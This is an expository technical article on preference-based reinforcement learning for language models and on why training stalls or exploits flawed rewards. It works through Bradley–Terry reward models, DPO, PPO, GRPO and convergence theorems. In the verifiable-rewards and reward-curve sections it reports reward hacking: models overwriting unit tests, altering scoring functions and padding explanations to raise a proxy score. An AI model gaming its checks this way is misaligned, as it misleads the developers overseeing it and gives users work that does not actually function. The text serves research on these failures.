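# Stalling and specification gaming when language models are optimised for reward

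## How language models are trained on preferences, and how to tell a stall from an exploit

A large language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions or write working code. In much of this later training, the model writes responses, some procedure scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores are a proxy for what the developers want. They may come from a second model fitted to human judgements, pairs of responses that people have ranked, or automatic checks such as software tests.

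Such training goes wrong in two main ways. It can stall, meaning that the score hardly moves for a long stretch although better responses exist. Or the model can exploit a flaw in the scoring, so that the score rises while the responses get worse. A remedy for one failure may not fix the other, so it matters which one has occurred in a given run.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

In this setting, researchers call the language model a policy, written π. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x). The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in y. The model usually receives a single reward, for the finished response.

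*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the pipeline that became standard around the release of ChatGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. Developers at that time used about ten thousand of these, mostly written by people. Labellers then compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response the labellers prefer. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Recent recipes have more stages and use far more computation for reinforcement learning, but they still include the same parts.

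A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, of which a labeller preferred one, y_w, to the other, y_l. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the first response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

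The reward model is normally itself a language model, with a final layer that puts out a single number. Developers fit it by minimising the average, over all the pairs in their data, of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the reward model ranks it correctly by a margin of 2, and 2.13 if the model ranks it wrongly by the same margin. Training therefore corrects the model most strongly on the pairs it ranks wrongly.

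The procedure assumes that there is a true reward, unavailable to the developers, which encodes the traits they want and which the labellers' choices reflect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly in their paper *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Training instead optimises the score from the reward model, which is called a proxy reward. The reward model can be wrong because the labellers were wrong, and it can also be wrong about responses unlike any in its training data.

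### The objective and its optimum

That second kind of error is one reason why developers of preference-trained models seldom maximise the proxy alone. They also charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model from which training started. For each prompt the standard objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For example, a policy that writes only the better half of what the reference policy would write, in unchanged proportions, has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The coefficient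 β sets how much each nat lowers the objective.

This objective has an exact optimum, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing both terms of the objective as a single average gives β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π∗). The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π∗.

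Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and the proxy gives them rewards of 1 and 0. The optimal policy chooses the first response 73% of the time with β = 1, and 99.995% of the time with β = 0.1. A small β helps if the proxy is right, but if the proxy has overrated the first response, the policy will repeat that mistake almost every time.

### How training moves the policy

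Nobody can compute π∗ directly for a language model, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Developers instead approach it in small steps, by gradient ascent. The gradient is the direction in which a change of the model's parameters raises the objective fastest. For the reward term it is

∇J = E[A(x, y)·∇log π(y|x)],

where A, the advantage, is the reward of a response minus the policy's average reward on that prompt. The procedure is to sample some responses, score them, and make those that beat the average more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the average leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes its estimates less noisy. The KL term enters either as a deduction from each reward or as a separate part of the loss.

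The formula implies that training can stall when nearly all the responses the policy is likely to write earn the same reward. Their advantages are then close to zero, and so is the gradient, however good some unlikely response may be.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in early preference training, adds two things. Its developers wanted to take several steps on one batch of samples without letting the policy lurch. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model sampled it, and maximises

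min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

with ε typically 0.1 or 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 1 + ε times as likely as before, it contributes no further push, and the same happens in reverse for a token with a negative one. This limits the change per batch. It does not hold the policy near π_ref over a long run, which is the job of the KL penalty. PPO's other addition is a value model, which predicts the reward to come at each token and so supplies the baseline for the advantage.

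The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with it. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same question, 64 in that work, and sets the advantage of response i to

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 16 of the 64 responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all 64 earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore restrict training to problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

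### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for π∗ and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β·log(π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The awkward term is Z(x), but it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward-model loss, with the trainable policy π in place of π∗, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

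−log σ(β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The scaled log-ratio β·log(π/π_ref) thus acts as an implicit reward, and fitting the policy amounts to fitting a reward model of this form. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response, y_w, and lowers that of the other, y_l, with a weight of σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). The weight is one half at the start, when π equals π_ref. It approaches 1 for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly by a wide margin and 0 for pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. DPO removes the separate reward model from the pipeline, but the policy still optimises a proxy because it learns from a finite set of fallible comparisons.

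### Verifiable rewards are proxies too

Developers can often replace the reward model with a program for mathematics and programming tasks. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, reserve the term "verifiable rewards" for scores from a deterministic or auditable check, such as a compiler, a unit test (a program that runs code and compares the result with the expected one) or a formal proof checker. The reward is commonly 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

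Such checks have no labellers to mislead, and Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty, partly because these rewards are less prone to over-optimisation. They can still be over-optimised, because a test suite checks only whether a program passes its tests, while the developer wants a program that works. Code can pass every available test and fail on inputs that the tests omit, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) note in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) calls the verifier in mathematics and code exact, which is too generous for code. The same paper cites a finding that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair problems, accept an incorrect patch. Answer checks in mathematics have a similar but smaller flaw, since a correct final number earns full reward whatever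 reasoning led to it. A model that can edit files may also be able to change the check itself. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists overwritten unit tests and altered scoring functions among the known cases.

Three terms for these failures overlap. Specification gaming is the broadest. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". For example, a boat in a racing game circled to hit the same bonus targets and never finished the race. Reward hacking is specification gaming in which training raises the proxy reward at the expense of the true reward, though many papers use the term for any exploitation of a badly specified reward. Overoptimisation is the stage of training in which further optimisation of the proxy lowers the true reward. A policy may have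 gained a lot of true reward before it reaches that stage.

### Saddle points, local maxima and plateaus

Stalls have their own vocabulary, which comes from the geometry of the objective. A stationary point is a setting of the parameters at which the gradient is zero, so that gradient ascent has no direction to follow. Two parameters are enough to show the main kinds. Take

f(u, v) = exp(−(u + 2)² − v²) + 3·exp(−(u − 2)² − v²).

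Its graph is a plain with two hills, one of height 1 at (−2, 0) and one of height 3 at (2, 0). The top of the lower hill is a local maximum because every small step from it leads down, even though the other hill is higher. A saddle point lies between the hills, near (−0.16, 0). A step from there towards either hill leads up, and a step sideways, along v, leads down.

Gradient ascent that starts exactly on the dividing line u ≈ −0.16 moves to the saddle and stays there. If it starts slightly to one side, it slows down near the saddle, where the slope is tiny, and eventually climbs the hill on that side, which may be the lower one. Far from both hills, the function has a plateau, where the gradient is not zero but is too small to be useful. At (2, 4), straight across from the higher summit, the slope is about 0.000003.

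Plain gradient ascent never leaves a local maximum. It usually escapes saddles and plateaus, but escaping can take longer than any training budget allows, and until then the reward curve looks the same in all three cases. Language models also have their own flat regions, where the policy is nearly certain of what it will write.

Razin and colleagues explain that stalls and exploits can come from separate defects in one reward model. If the reward model ranks responses inaccurately, training that raises its reward may not raise the true reward. If it gives nearly the same reward to all the responses that the policy is likely to write, the training objective is almost flat and progress can stall, even when the model ranks every pair correctly.

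### What the reward curves show

| State of the run | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy training | Rises | Rises |
| Stall | Flat, although better policies exist | Flat |
| Overoptimisation | Rises | Falls, sometimes after an initial rise |
| Stall on a mediocre exploit | Rises, then flat below its attainable maximum | Low, then flat |

The last row combines the two failures. The policy has found a trick that earns some proxy reward, and small changes to the trick earn less, so training stalls at a local maximum. Other policies would score higher, and some of them may be honest.

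A developer normally sees only the middle column, which isn't enough to tell the four rows apart. The curve rises during both healthy training and overoptimisation. It ends flat in both kinds of stall, and also when a run has simply finished.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured how misleading the proxy can be in a setting where they could compute the true reward. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request. The true reward measured how well the explanation named the features that determined the decision. The rules cover 124,416 possible situations, few enough to enumerate, so the researchers could score every explanation exactly, whichever reward the model was training on. All runs started from a true reward of 0.731 and lasted 150 steps.

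Training on the exact reward brought the score on unseen rules to 0.871, averaged over two runs. A second reward checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. It reached its maximum of 1.000 almost at once, which left 137 of the 150 steps with no learning signal, and the true reward ended at 0.714, about where it began. This is an unusual stall, in which the proxy is flat because it cannot rise any further. A third reward checked whether the cited features were sufficient to fix the decision. Citing more features can never lower this score, and the model learned to pad its explanations. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The proxy ended at 0.940 and the true reward at 0.667.

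Ranking these rewards by their final reported scores would have put the best one last. The task is narrow and the models are small. The size of the damage from padding varied between set-ups, but the sufficiency reward lowered true reward in all ten replication runs, and in seven of them by more than two standard errors.

For pass-or-fail verifiers, training logs alone cannot show whether all the accepted responses are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of training, including prompts, responses, verdicts, probabilities and gradients, has the same distribution whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. This is because correctness affects training only through the verdict. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore raise its alarm equally often in both cases.

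The theorem covers monitors that have no other knowledge of the task, but people often have some. Arunkumar and colleagues correctly predicted that padding would show up as a growing number of cited features. They could predict this because they knew what a good explanation looks like, which is information about the true reward. Without such a prediction, a developer has to get that information another way, for instance by having people check a sample of the responses that the verifier accepted.

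## Stalls near confident policies

A policy that is nearly certain of what it will write learns slowly, even when it is wrong. A model small enough to solve by hand shows why. Take one prompt with a short list of possible responses, and give each response y its own adjustable number θ_y, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(y) = e^(θ_y) / Σ_z e^(θ_z).

In a tabular softmax policy, the simpler case, each response has its own independently adjustable logit. A language model also uses softmax to choose each token, but its logits come from a network whose parameters are shared across all prompts.

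### How fast each logit moves

Write J for the policy's average reward. Raising θ_y by a small amount d raises π(y) by π(y)(1 − π(y))·d and lowers every other probability π(z) by π(z)π(y)·d. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

∂J/∂θ_y = π(y)·(r(y) − J) = π(y)·A(y).

Plain gradient ascent on the average reward, known as policy gradient or REINFORCE, moves each response's logit at a speed equal to the response's probability times its advantage. The logit of a rare response therefore barely moves, even if the response is good. If one unit of time is one step at a learning rate of 1, or ten steps at 0.1, the logit of a response with an advantage of 0.2 moves at a speed of 0.1 when the policy writes that response half the time, and at 0.0000002 when the policy writes it once in a million attempts.

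The average reward rises at the rate Σ(π(y)A(y))², which is never negative and is zero only if π(y)A(y) = 0 for every response. Finite logits give every response some probability, so the rate is zero only if every advantage is zero, which happens only when all the rewards are equal. If the rewards are not all equal, no finite setting of the logits is a stationary point.

The stationary points are the corners of the space of possible policies, where one response has probability one. Policies approach these corners only in the limit, as the gap between one logit and the others grows to infinity. Suppose there are three responses with different rewards. At the best response's corner, any shift of probability lowers the average reward, so the corner attracts. At the worst response's corner, any shift raises it, so the corner repels. At the middle response's corner, a shift towards the best response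 raises the average reward and a shift towards the worst lowers it, so this corner is a saddle point. Training never reaches the saddle point exactly, but it can stay nearby for a very long time.

### Two responses

With two responses the waiting time has an exact formula. Let their rewards differ by Δ, and let π be the probability of the better one. Its advantage is (1 − π)Δ and the other's is −πΔ, so the two logits move in opposite directions, each at speed π(1 − π)Δ. The gap between them changes twice as fast, and each unit of gap changes π by π(1 − π). Hence

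dπ/dt = 2Δπ²(1 − π)².

When π is small, it grows at a rate of about 2Δπ², so the time needed to reach π = 1/2 from a starting probability π₀ is about 1/(2Δπ₀). The first doubling, from π₀ to 2π₀, takes about half of that time. The average reward rises by only Δπ₀ during this doubling, so the reward curve looks like that of a run that has finished.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, named this sensitivity to the starting point the "softmax gravity well". They proved that policy gradient can remain near a policy that almost always gives a wrong response for a number of steps inversely proportional to the best response's starting probability and to the reward gap, as in the formula above. The wait grows exponentially with the wrong response's lead in logits, multiplying by about 2.7 for each extra unit.

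Natural policy gradient removes the factor π(y), which causes the delay. It measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move, whereas plain gradient ascent measures how far the parameters move. For a tabular softmax policy, each logit then moves at speed A(y), however rare the response is. In the two-response case, dπ/dt becomes Δπ(1 − π), and the escape time becomes about ln(1/π₀)/Δ. The table compares the two methods for Δ = 0.2.

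| Starting probability of the better response | Time to reach 1/2, policy gradient | Time to reach 1/2, natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 2,500 | 35 |
| 0.000001 | 2,500,000 | 69 |

These figures assume that the optimiser has the exact value of every advantage. A real training run estimates advantages from samples, and a response with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million samples. Natural policy gradient learns effectively from such a response after it has been sampled, but does not reduce the number of samples needed to find it.

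### A bad response can push the best one back

A second effect appears when there is a third response. Suppose the policy nearly always writes an adequate response, with a reward of 0.8, and occasionally writes an excellent or terrible one. Its average reward is 0.784.

| Response | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Speed of logit | Relative change in probability per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
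| Excellent | 1 | 0.01 | +0.216 | +0.0022 | −1.3% |
| Adequate | 0.8 | 0.98 | +0.016 | +0.0157 | +0.05% |
| Terrible | −1 | 0.01 | −1.784 | −0.0178 | −3.3% |

The excellent response has by far the largest advantage, and its logit rises. But the terrible response has pulled the average reward below 0.8, which gives the adequate response a small positive advantage too. Because the policy produces the adequate response 98 times as often as the excellent one, the adequate response's logit rises seven times as fast. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the excellent response becomes less likely. The average reward still rises, by about 0.0006 per unit of time, because the terrible response's probability falls even faster.

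Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the condition for this reversal. Near the middle corner, the best response gains on the dominant one only if

π(best)/π(worst) ≥ (r(middle) − r(worst)) / (2·(r(best) − r(middle))).

Here the right-hand side is 1.8/0.4 = 4.5, and the ratio starts at 1. Integrating the equations shows that the probability of the excellent response falls from 0.01 to about 0.0057 over about 240 units of time. By then the terrible response is rare enough that the probability of the excellent response starts to rise. It reaches one half after about 1,000 units, compared with 270 if the terrible response were absent. Natural policy gradient would take about 23 units, because from the start it raises the probability of every response with a positive advantage.

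The example also shows why a rising reward curve is poor evidence that a run is approaching its best policy. For the first 240 units, the average reward keeps rising while the policy moves away from the response it should learn.

### Coverage collapse

How bad can this get if the starting model is good? Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure the quality of a starting model by its coverage,

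C = average over prompts of 1/π(optimal responses | x).

Coverage is the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response, so a smaller number is better. A model with a coverage of 6 finds an optimal response in about six attempts, but training it to write one every time may still be difficult.

Their Theorem 2.1 shows that policy gradient can nevertheless need exponentially many steps to get within ε of the maximum reward and stay there, for some ε no larger than 1/64. The setting is deliberately favourable. It has a single prompt and a tabular softmax policy, so no other prompt interferes, and the gradients are exact, so there is no sampling noise. The starting coverage is 6, and the learning rate α can take any fixed value up to 1/5.

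In the construction, the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6. A runner-up has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a probability of 1/3. The remaining half of the probability is spread thinly over at least 1/ε worthless responses with a reward of 0. Huang and colleagues prove that if the policy meets the target from step T onwards, then at some earlier step its coverage was worse than e^(1/(4√ε))/7, and that

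T ≥ e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630·α·√ε).

For ε = 0.0001 and α = 1/5, the probability of the best response falls below one in ten billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps. For ε = 0.001, the same formula gives a lower bound of only about 680 steps, so the exponential term matters for demanding targets.

The mechanism is the same as in the three-response example. At the start, the best response and the runner-up have nearly the same advantage, but the runner-up is twice as likely, so its logit rises twice as fast. Each worthless response is so rare that its own logit hardly moves, so these responses lose probability mainly because the runner-up's logit is rising. The best response loses probability for the same reason. In the proof, it remains less than four times as likely as all the worthless responses combined throughout this phase, so its probability shrinks along with theirs, even though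 the average reward rises at every step.

The policy loses little reward in the stall that the theorem describes, because it gets stuck on the runner-up, which is worth 0.9997 in the example with ε = 0.0001. The 57 billion steps add only the remaining 0.0003. The theorem shows that good coverage at the start does not guarantee good coverage later, and that the loss of coverage can be exponential even without noise.

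Huang and colleagues simulated a milder version in which the gap between the top two rewards is large enough to matter. The best response earns a reward of 1, the runner-up 0.8 and a hundred others 0. The model starts with a probability of 1/16 on the best response and 1/3 on the runner-up. With a learning rate of 1 and a weak KL penalty towards the starting model (β of about 0.04), gradient ascent needed 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Sampling from the starting model would have found the best response in 16 attempts on average.

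### Why a penalty for leaving the base model does not help

The usual KL penalty does not prevent the collapse, even though it penalises the policy for moving away from a base model with good coverage. The theorem holds for every strength of the penalty, including zero, provided the reference policy stays fixed at the base model.

The first reason is that a strong penalty makes the target unreachable. The base model gives the runner-up twice the probability of the best option, and the reward gap of 3ε has to reverse that ratio decisively. Huang and colleagues show that this requires a penalty coefficient β of at most 3ε/ln 4, or about 2.2ε. For ε = 0.0001, this limit is about 0.0002.

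A penalty that weak acts too late. It changes the speed of each logit to

π(y)·(Q(y) − average of Q), where Q(y) = r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_base(y)).

As the best response becomes rarer than it was in the base model, the penalty term in Q raises its effective reward, but only logarithmically. A thousandfold fall in probability adds 6.9β, which is 0.0015 here. The same fall shrinks the factor π(y) in front a thousandfold, and this factor scales both the original reward and the increase from the penalty.

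The penalty may still make the collapse less severe. Huang and colleagues prove a stronger lower bound for the case without it, with 1/(16ε) in the exponent instead of the general bound's 1/(4√ε). They propose keeping the penalty strong and regularly resetting the reference to the latest policy, which cut the simulation from 7,364 steps to 520.

### Long chains of decisions

All these examples treat a response as a single choice. An agent that browses or writes software makes many choices in a row, and the value of an early choice depends on how well the policy handles later ones. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that stalls can compound over such a sequence.

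Earlier work had proved that softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the optimum in problems of this kind. To study how long this takes, Li and colleagues built a chain of states, or situations, with at most three actions in each. Training uses exact gradients and starts from a policy that chooses uniformly among the actions. Until the policy has learned to act well in the states nearer the end of the chain, the gradient favours the wrong action in the earlier ones, and the policy becomes confident in it. By the time the gradient starts to favour the correct action, the policy rarely chooses it. If one main state takes T steps to learn, the state two places later in the order of learning takes at least on the order of T^1.5 steps. Ignoring constants, if the first takes 1,000 steps, the state two places later takes at least 32,000, and the state two places after that at least 5.6 million.

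The resulting bound on the number of steps is

(c₁/η)·|S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ))),

where |S| is the number of states, η is the learning rate, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. The bound is therefore an exponential within an exponential, and it applies even to a modest target, an average shortfall of 0.07 when single rewards range from −1 to 1. For natural policy gradient, by contrast, the number of steps has a known upper limit that grows only polynomially with the horizon and does not depend on the number of states.

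Li and colleagues suggest that this contrast helps to explain why PPO, which descends from natural policy gradient, works well in practice. That explanation is incomplete for language models. Huang and colleagues' guarantees for PPO-like methods rely on a KL penalty towards a recent policy, and they leave open whether PPO's clipping alone preserves coverage. Li and colleagues also designed their chain to make learning as slow as possible, and nobody has shown that ordinary agent tasks resemble it.

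### Gating the update

Natural policy gradient changes how every logit moves. Mei and Osband study a more selective change, called delightful policy gradient. It multiplies each response's term in the policy gradient by a weight, or gate,

w(y) = σ(A(y)·(−log π(y))/τ),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and τ is a temperature. The quantity −log π(y), the surprisal, is large for rare responses. A rare response with a positive advantage thus gets a weight near 1, and a rare response with a negative advantage gets a weight near 0. A response that the policy writes almost always has hardly any surprisal, so its weight is about one half. As τ approaches zero, the gate simply discards every response with a negative advantage.

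This addresses the backward push from bad responses. In the example with the excellent, adequate and terrible responses, discarding the terrible one's term makes the excellent response's probability grow by 0.37% per unit of time instead of shrinking by 1.3%. However, the average reward falls slightly at first, by about 0.00002 per unit of time, because the update no longer pushes directly against the terrible response.

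Mei and Osband prove that, near a wrong corner, the zero-temperature gate lets the best response gain on the dominant one, provided the best response holds a reasonable share of the remaining probability. With K responses, the time to leave the neighbourhood of the corner or draw level with the dominant response is at most

(4K/(Δ·ε₀))·ln(π₀(dominant)/π₀(best)),

where ε₀ is the total starting probability of everything except the dominant response. The logarithm is the improvement that the paper emphasises, but ε₀ in the denominator matters as much. If all the alternatives are rare, the bound is still very large. The two-response case makes this plain. The only response to discard there is the dominant one, and doing so gives dπ/dt = 2Δπ²(1 − π)³, which is slightly slower than plain policy gradient. The gate stops bad responses from holding a good one back, but a good response that is rare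 still moves slowly.

In simulations with rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, the gated method's escape time grew roughly in proportion to 1/Δ, while policy gradient's grew faster. Mei and Osband also prove that a variant of the gated method, which multiplies each probability by an exponential of its positive advantage, converges to the best response from any starting point. Like natural policy gradient, this variant omits the factor π(y) from the rate at which the logits change, so the proof does not directly apply to the gated update.

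### From small models to language models

The slowdown near a confident policy also occurs in real networks. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a policy produces one kind of outcome with probability p, the size of the policy gradient is at most proportional to 1 − p as p approaches 1. The result holds for language models that write token by token, under a mild condition on how sharply the logits respond to changes in the parameters.

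Their experiments come close to reproducing the middle corner. The goal was for a model to solve a task when it could and otherwise take a safe fallback, such as answering "I don't know". The reward was 1 for success, c for the fallback and 0 for an error. In a maze task with a small network and c = 0.4, two common policy-gradient methods drove the policy to take the fallback every time, within a few steps. With one of the methods, every value of c tested from 0.3 upwards gave the same collapse, while at 0.1 the policy stopped taking the fallback. Bonuses for keeping the policy random did not help.

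Language models behaved in the same way. With c = 0.4, a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to abstain on every mathematics problem in its training set. In a version of the game Minesweeper with c = 0.5, a model with 4 billion parameters ended with no successes and no errors, which means an average reward of 0.5. Arora and colleagues then trained the same model on a different objective,

(1 − c)·log P(success) + c·log(1 − P(error)).

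The gradient of log P is the gradient of P divided by P, so the logarithm cancels the factor that gives rare successes so little weight. The model trained on this objective succeeded in 77.4% of games and made an error in 6.0%. That scores about 0.86 under the original reward, so policy gradient had missed a much better policy. The mathematics result is less clear. The new objective produced 21% successes and 58% abstentions, which scores about 0.44 under the original reward, compared with 0.40 for always abstaining. The collapsed model therefore lost little reward, although it had stopped solving problems altogether.

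Even with the logarithm, training depends on sampling some successes. As in GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of attempts that all end in the fallback.

Shared parameters are the largest difference between the small models and real ones, and they can help or hurt. They can help because what a network learns on one prompt may raise the probability of a good response to another. A network can also raise the logits for a hundred wordings of the same correct answer together, whereas in a table each wording has its own logit, which changes very slowly.

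Shared parameters can also make stalls worse. In a tabular policy, if the policy has settled on a wrong action, some small change will still increase the expected reward. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Aouali and Sakhi, 2026), a study of recommendation systems that learn from logged choices, shows that a softmax policy with shared parameters can have true local maxima, whose number grows exponentially with the number of available actions.

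Sharing a parameter between situations can also make the gated update fail. Mei and Osband construct a case with two equally likely situations and a single parameter, which sets the probability p of acting in both. Acting earns 10 in one situation and −100 in the other, and not acting earns 0. The best policy is never to act, and plain policy gradient finds it. The zero-temperature gate discards the samples in which acting did harm, so p settles at 1/11, with an average reward of about −4.

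In their test on a real network, however, the gate helped. They first trained a small image classifier to give one particular wrong digit for every handwritten numeral, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it with rewards for correct answers. With ordinary policy gradient, the longer the network had been trained on the wrong digit, the more errors it still made after 10,000 steps of reward training. With the gate, the final error rate hardly depended on the length of the initial training. Both methods used Adam, an optimiser that enlarges steps when gradients are small, so that adjustment alone did not prevent the stall. On the maze task of Arora and colleagues, the gated method gave a worse trade-off between successes and errors than the logarithmic objective.

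The evidence from language models supports the general mechanism more firmly than the exponential rates. Models with billions of parameters get stuck on a safe, middling response when better policies exist. Huang and colleagues' theorem has no such direct test. It treats each response as a single unit, and its exponential lower bound comes from a constructed example with one prompt.

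## Rewards that barely distinguish between responses

A policy can also stall when it is far from confident, if the many different answers it writes all earn about the same reward.

For a tabular softmax policy, the average reward rises at the rate Σ(π(y)A(y))². No probability exceeds one, so this sum is at most Σπ(y)A(y)², the variance of the rewards that the policy earns on the prompt. The reward variance therefore limits how fast the policy can learn. Suppose a policy spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly over a thousand worthless answers and gives the remaining 0.1% to a perfect one. The variance is about 0.001, so the average reward cannot rise faster than 0.001 per unit of time. It actually rises at about a thousandth of that rate.

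Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar limit for models that write token by token. For a single prompt,

size of the gradient ≤ 6·L·γ·s^(2/3),

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards (the square root of their variance), L is the length of the response in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the logits can respond to a change in the parameters. If s shrinks a thousandfold, the limit shrinks a hundredfold.

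This limit does not depend on the average reward, so a prompt on which nearly every response earns 0.9 can give as weak a gradient as one on which nearly every response earns 0.1. The near-certain policies that get trapped at corners are a special case, since a policy that always writes the same response always earns the same reward. PPO faces the same limit at the start of each batch. Adam does not remove the problem, because it enlarges the update for the whole batch, and prompts with little reward variance still contribute little compared with the others.

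The researchers looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the seven datasets contained many prompts with almost no reward variance and a low average reward. In NarrativeQA, for example, the pretrained model often continued the given passage instead of answering the question about it, and its continuations all scored about equally badly. Reinforcement learning mostly changed the rewards of prompts that initially had some variance. The correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the change in its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning on correct answers.

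Poor exploration could also explain this result, because a policy that never samples a good answer cannot learn from it. To rule that out, the researchers built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly. They trained a network to spread its probability over several labels for each input, then gave a reward of 1 to a label outside that set and −1 to every other label. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning did not reach a high reward on these inputs in a reasonable time. Supervised training on the same labels quickly reached the maximum reward.

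The usual adjustments did not raise the reward. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning with default settings reached an average training reward of 0.101. Higher learning rates gave at most 0.053, higher sampling temperatures at most 0.077, and bonuses for randomness at most 0.080. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand raised the reward to 0.537. A shorter fine-tuning phase, with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled examples, gave 96% of the reward that the full phase gave. Supervised fine-tuning helps because it raises the probability of a labelled answer however rarely the policy writes it.

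### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a learned reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy does not measure how far apart the scores are.

Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a reward model scores them 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500. The reward model ranks every pair correctly, but the advantages are 500 times smaller than under the true reward, so plain policy gradient takes 500 times as long to make the same progress. Rescaling the scores to a standard range does not help if the reward model also gives −1 to gibberish that the policy never writes, because the gap between the gibberish and the three responses takes up most of the range.

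In their 2025 paper on reward models as teachers, Razin and colleagues turned this observation into a lower bound on training time. Let v be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time until the average reward on a prompt rises by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to

v^(−1/3).

This holds for both the proxy reward and the true reward. If v shrinks a thousandfold, the bound grows tenfold. The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the variance, so the policy cannot leave the flat region quickly. A small initial gradient would not be enough to prove the bound, because the gradient might grow quickly once training begins. The bound applies to models that generate text token by token, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

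Two further theorems apply to tabular policies. For any starting policy, some reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly but takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount, because it scores all the likely responses almost equally. Another ranks almost every pair wrongly but raises the true reward quickly, because it gives one good response a much higher score than everything else. The time this takes is at most proportional to 1/π₀(y), where π₀(y) is the starting probability of that response. Fast and slow reward models exist at almost every level of accuracy, so inaccuracy does not in itself make the true reward rise faster.

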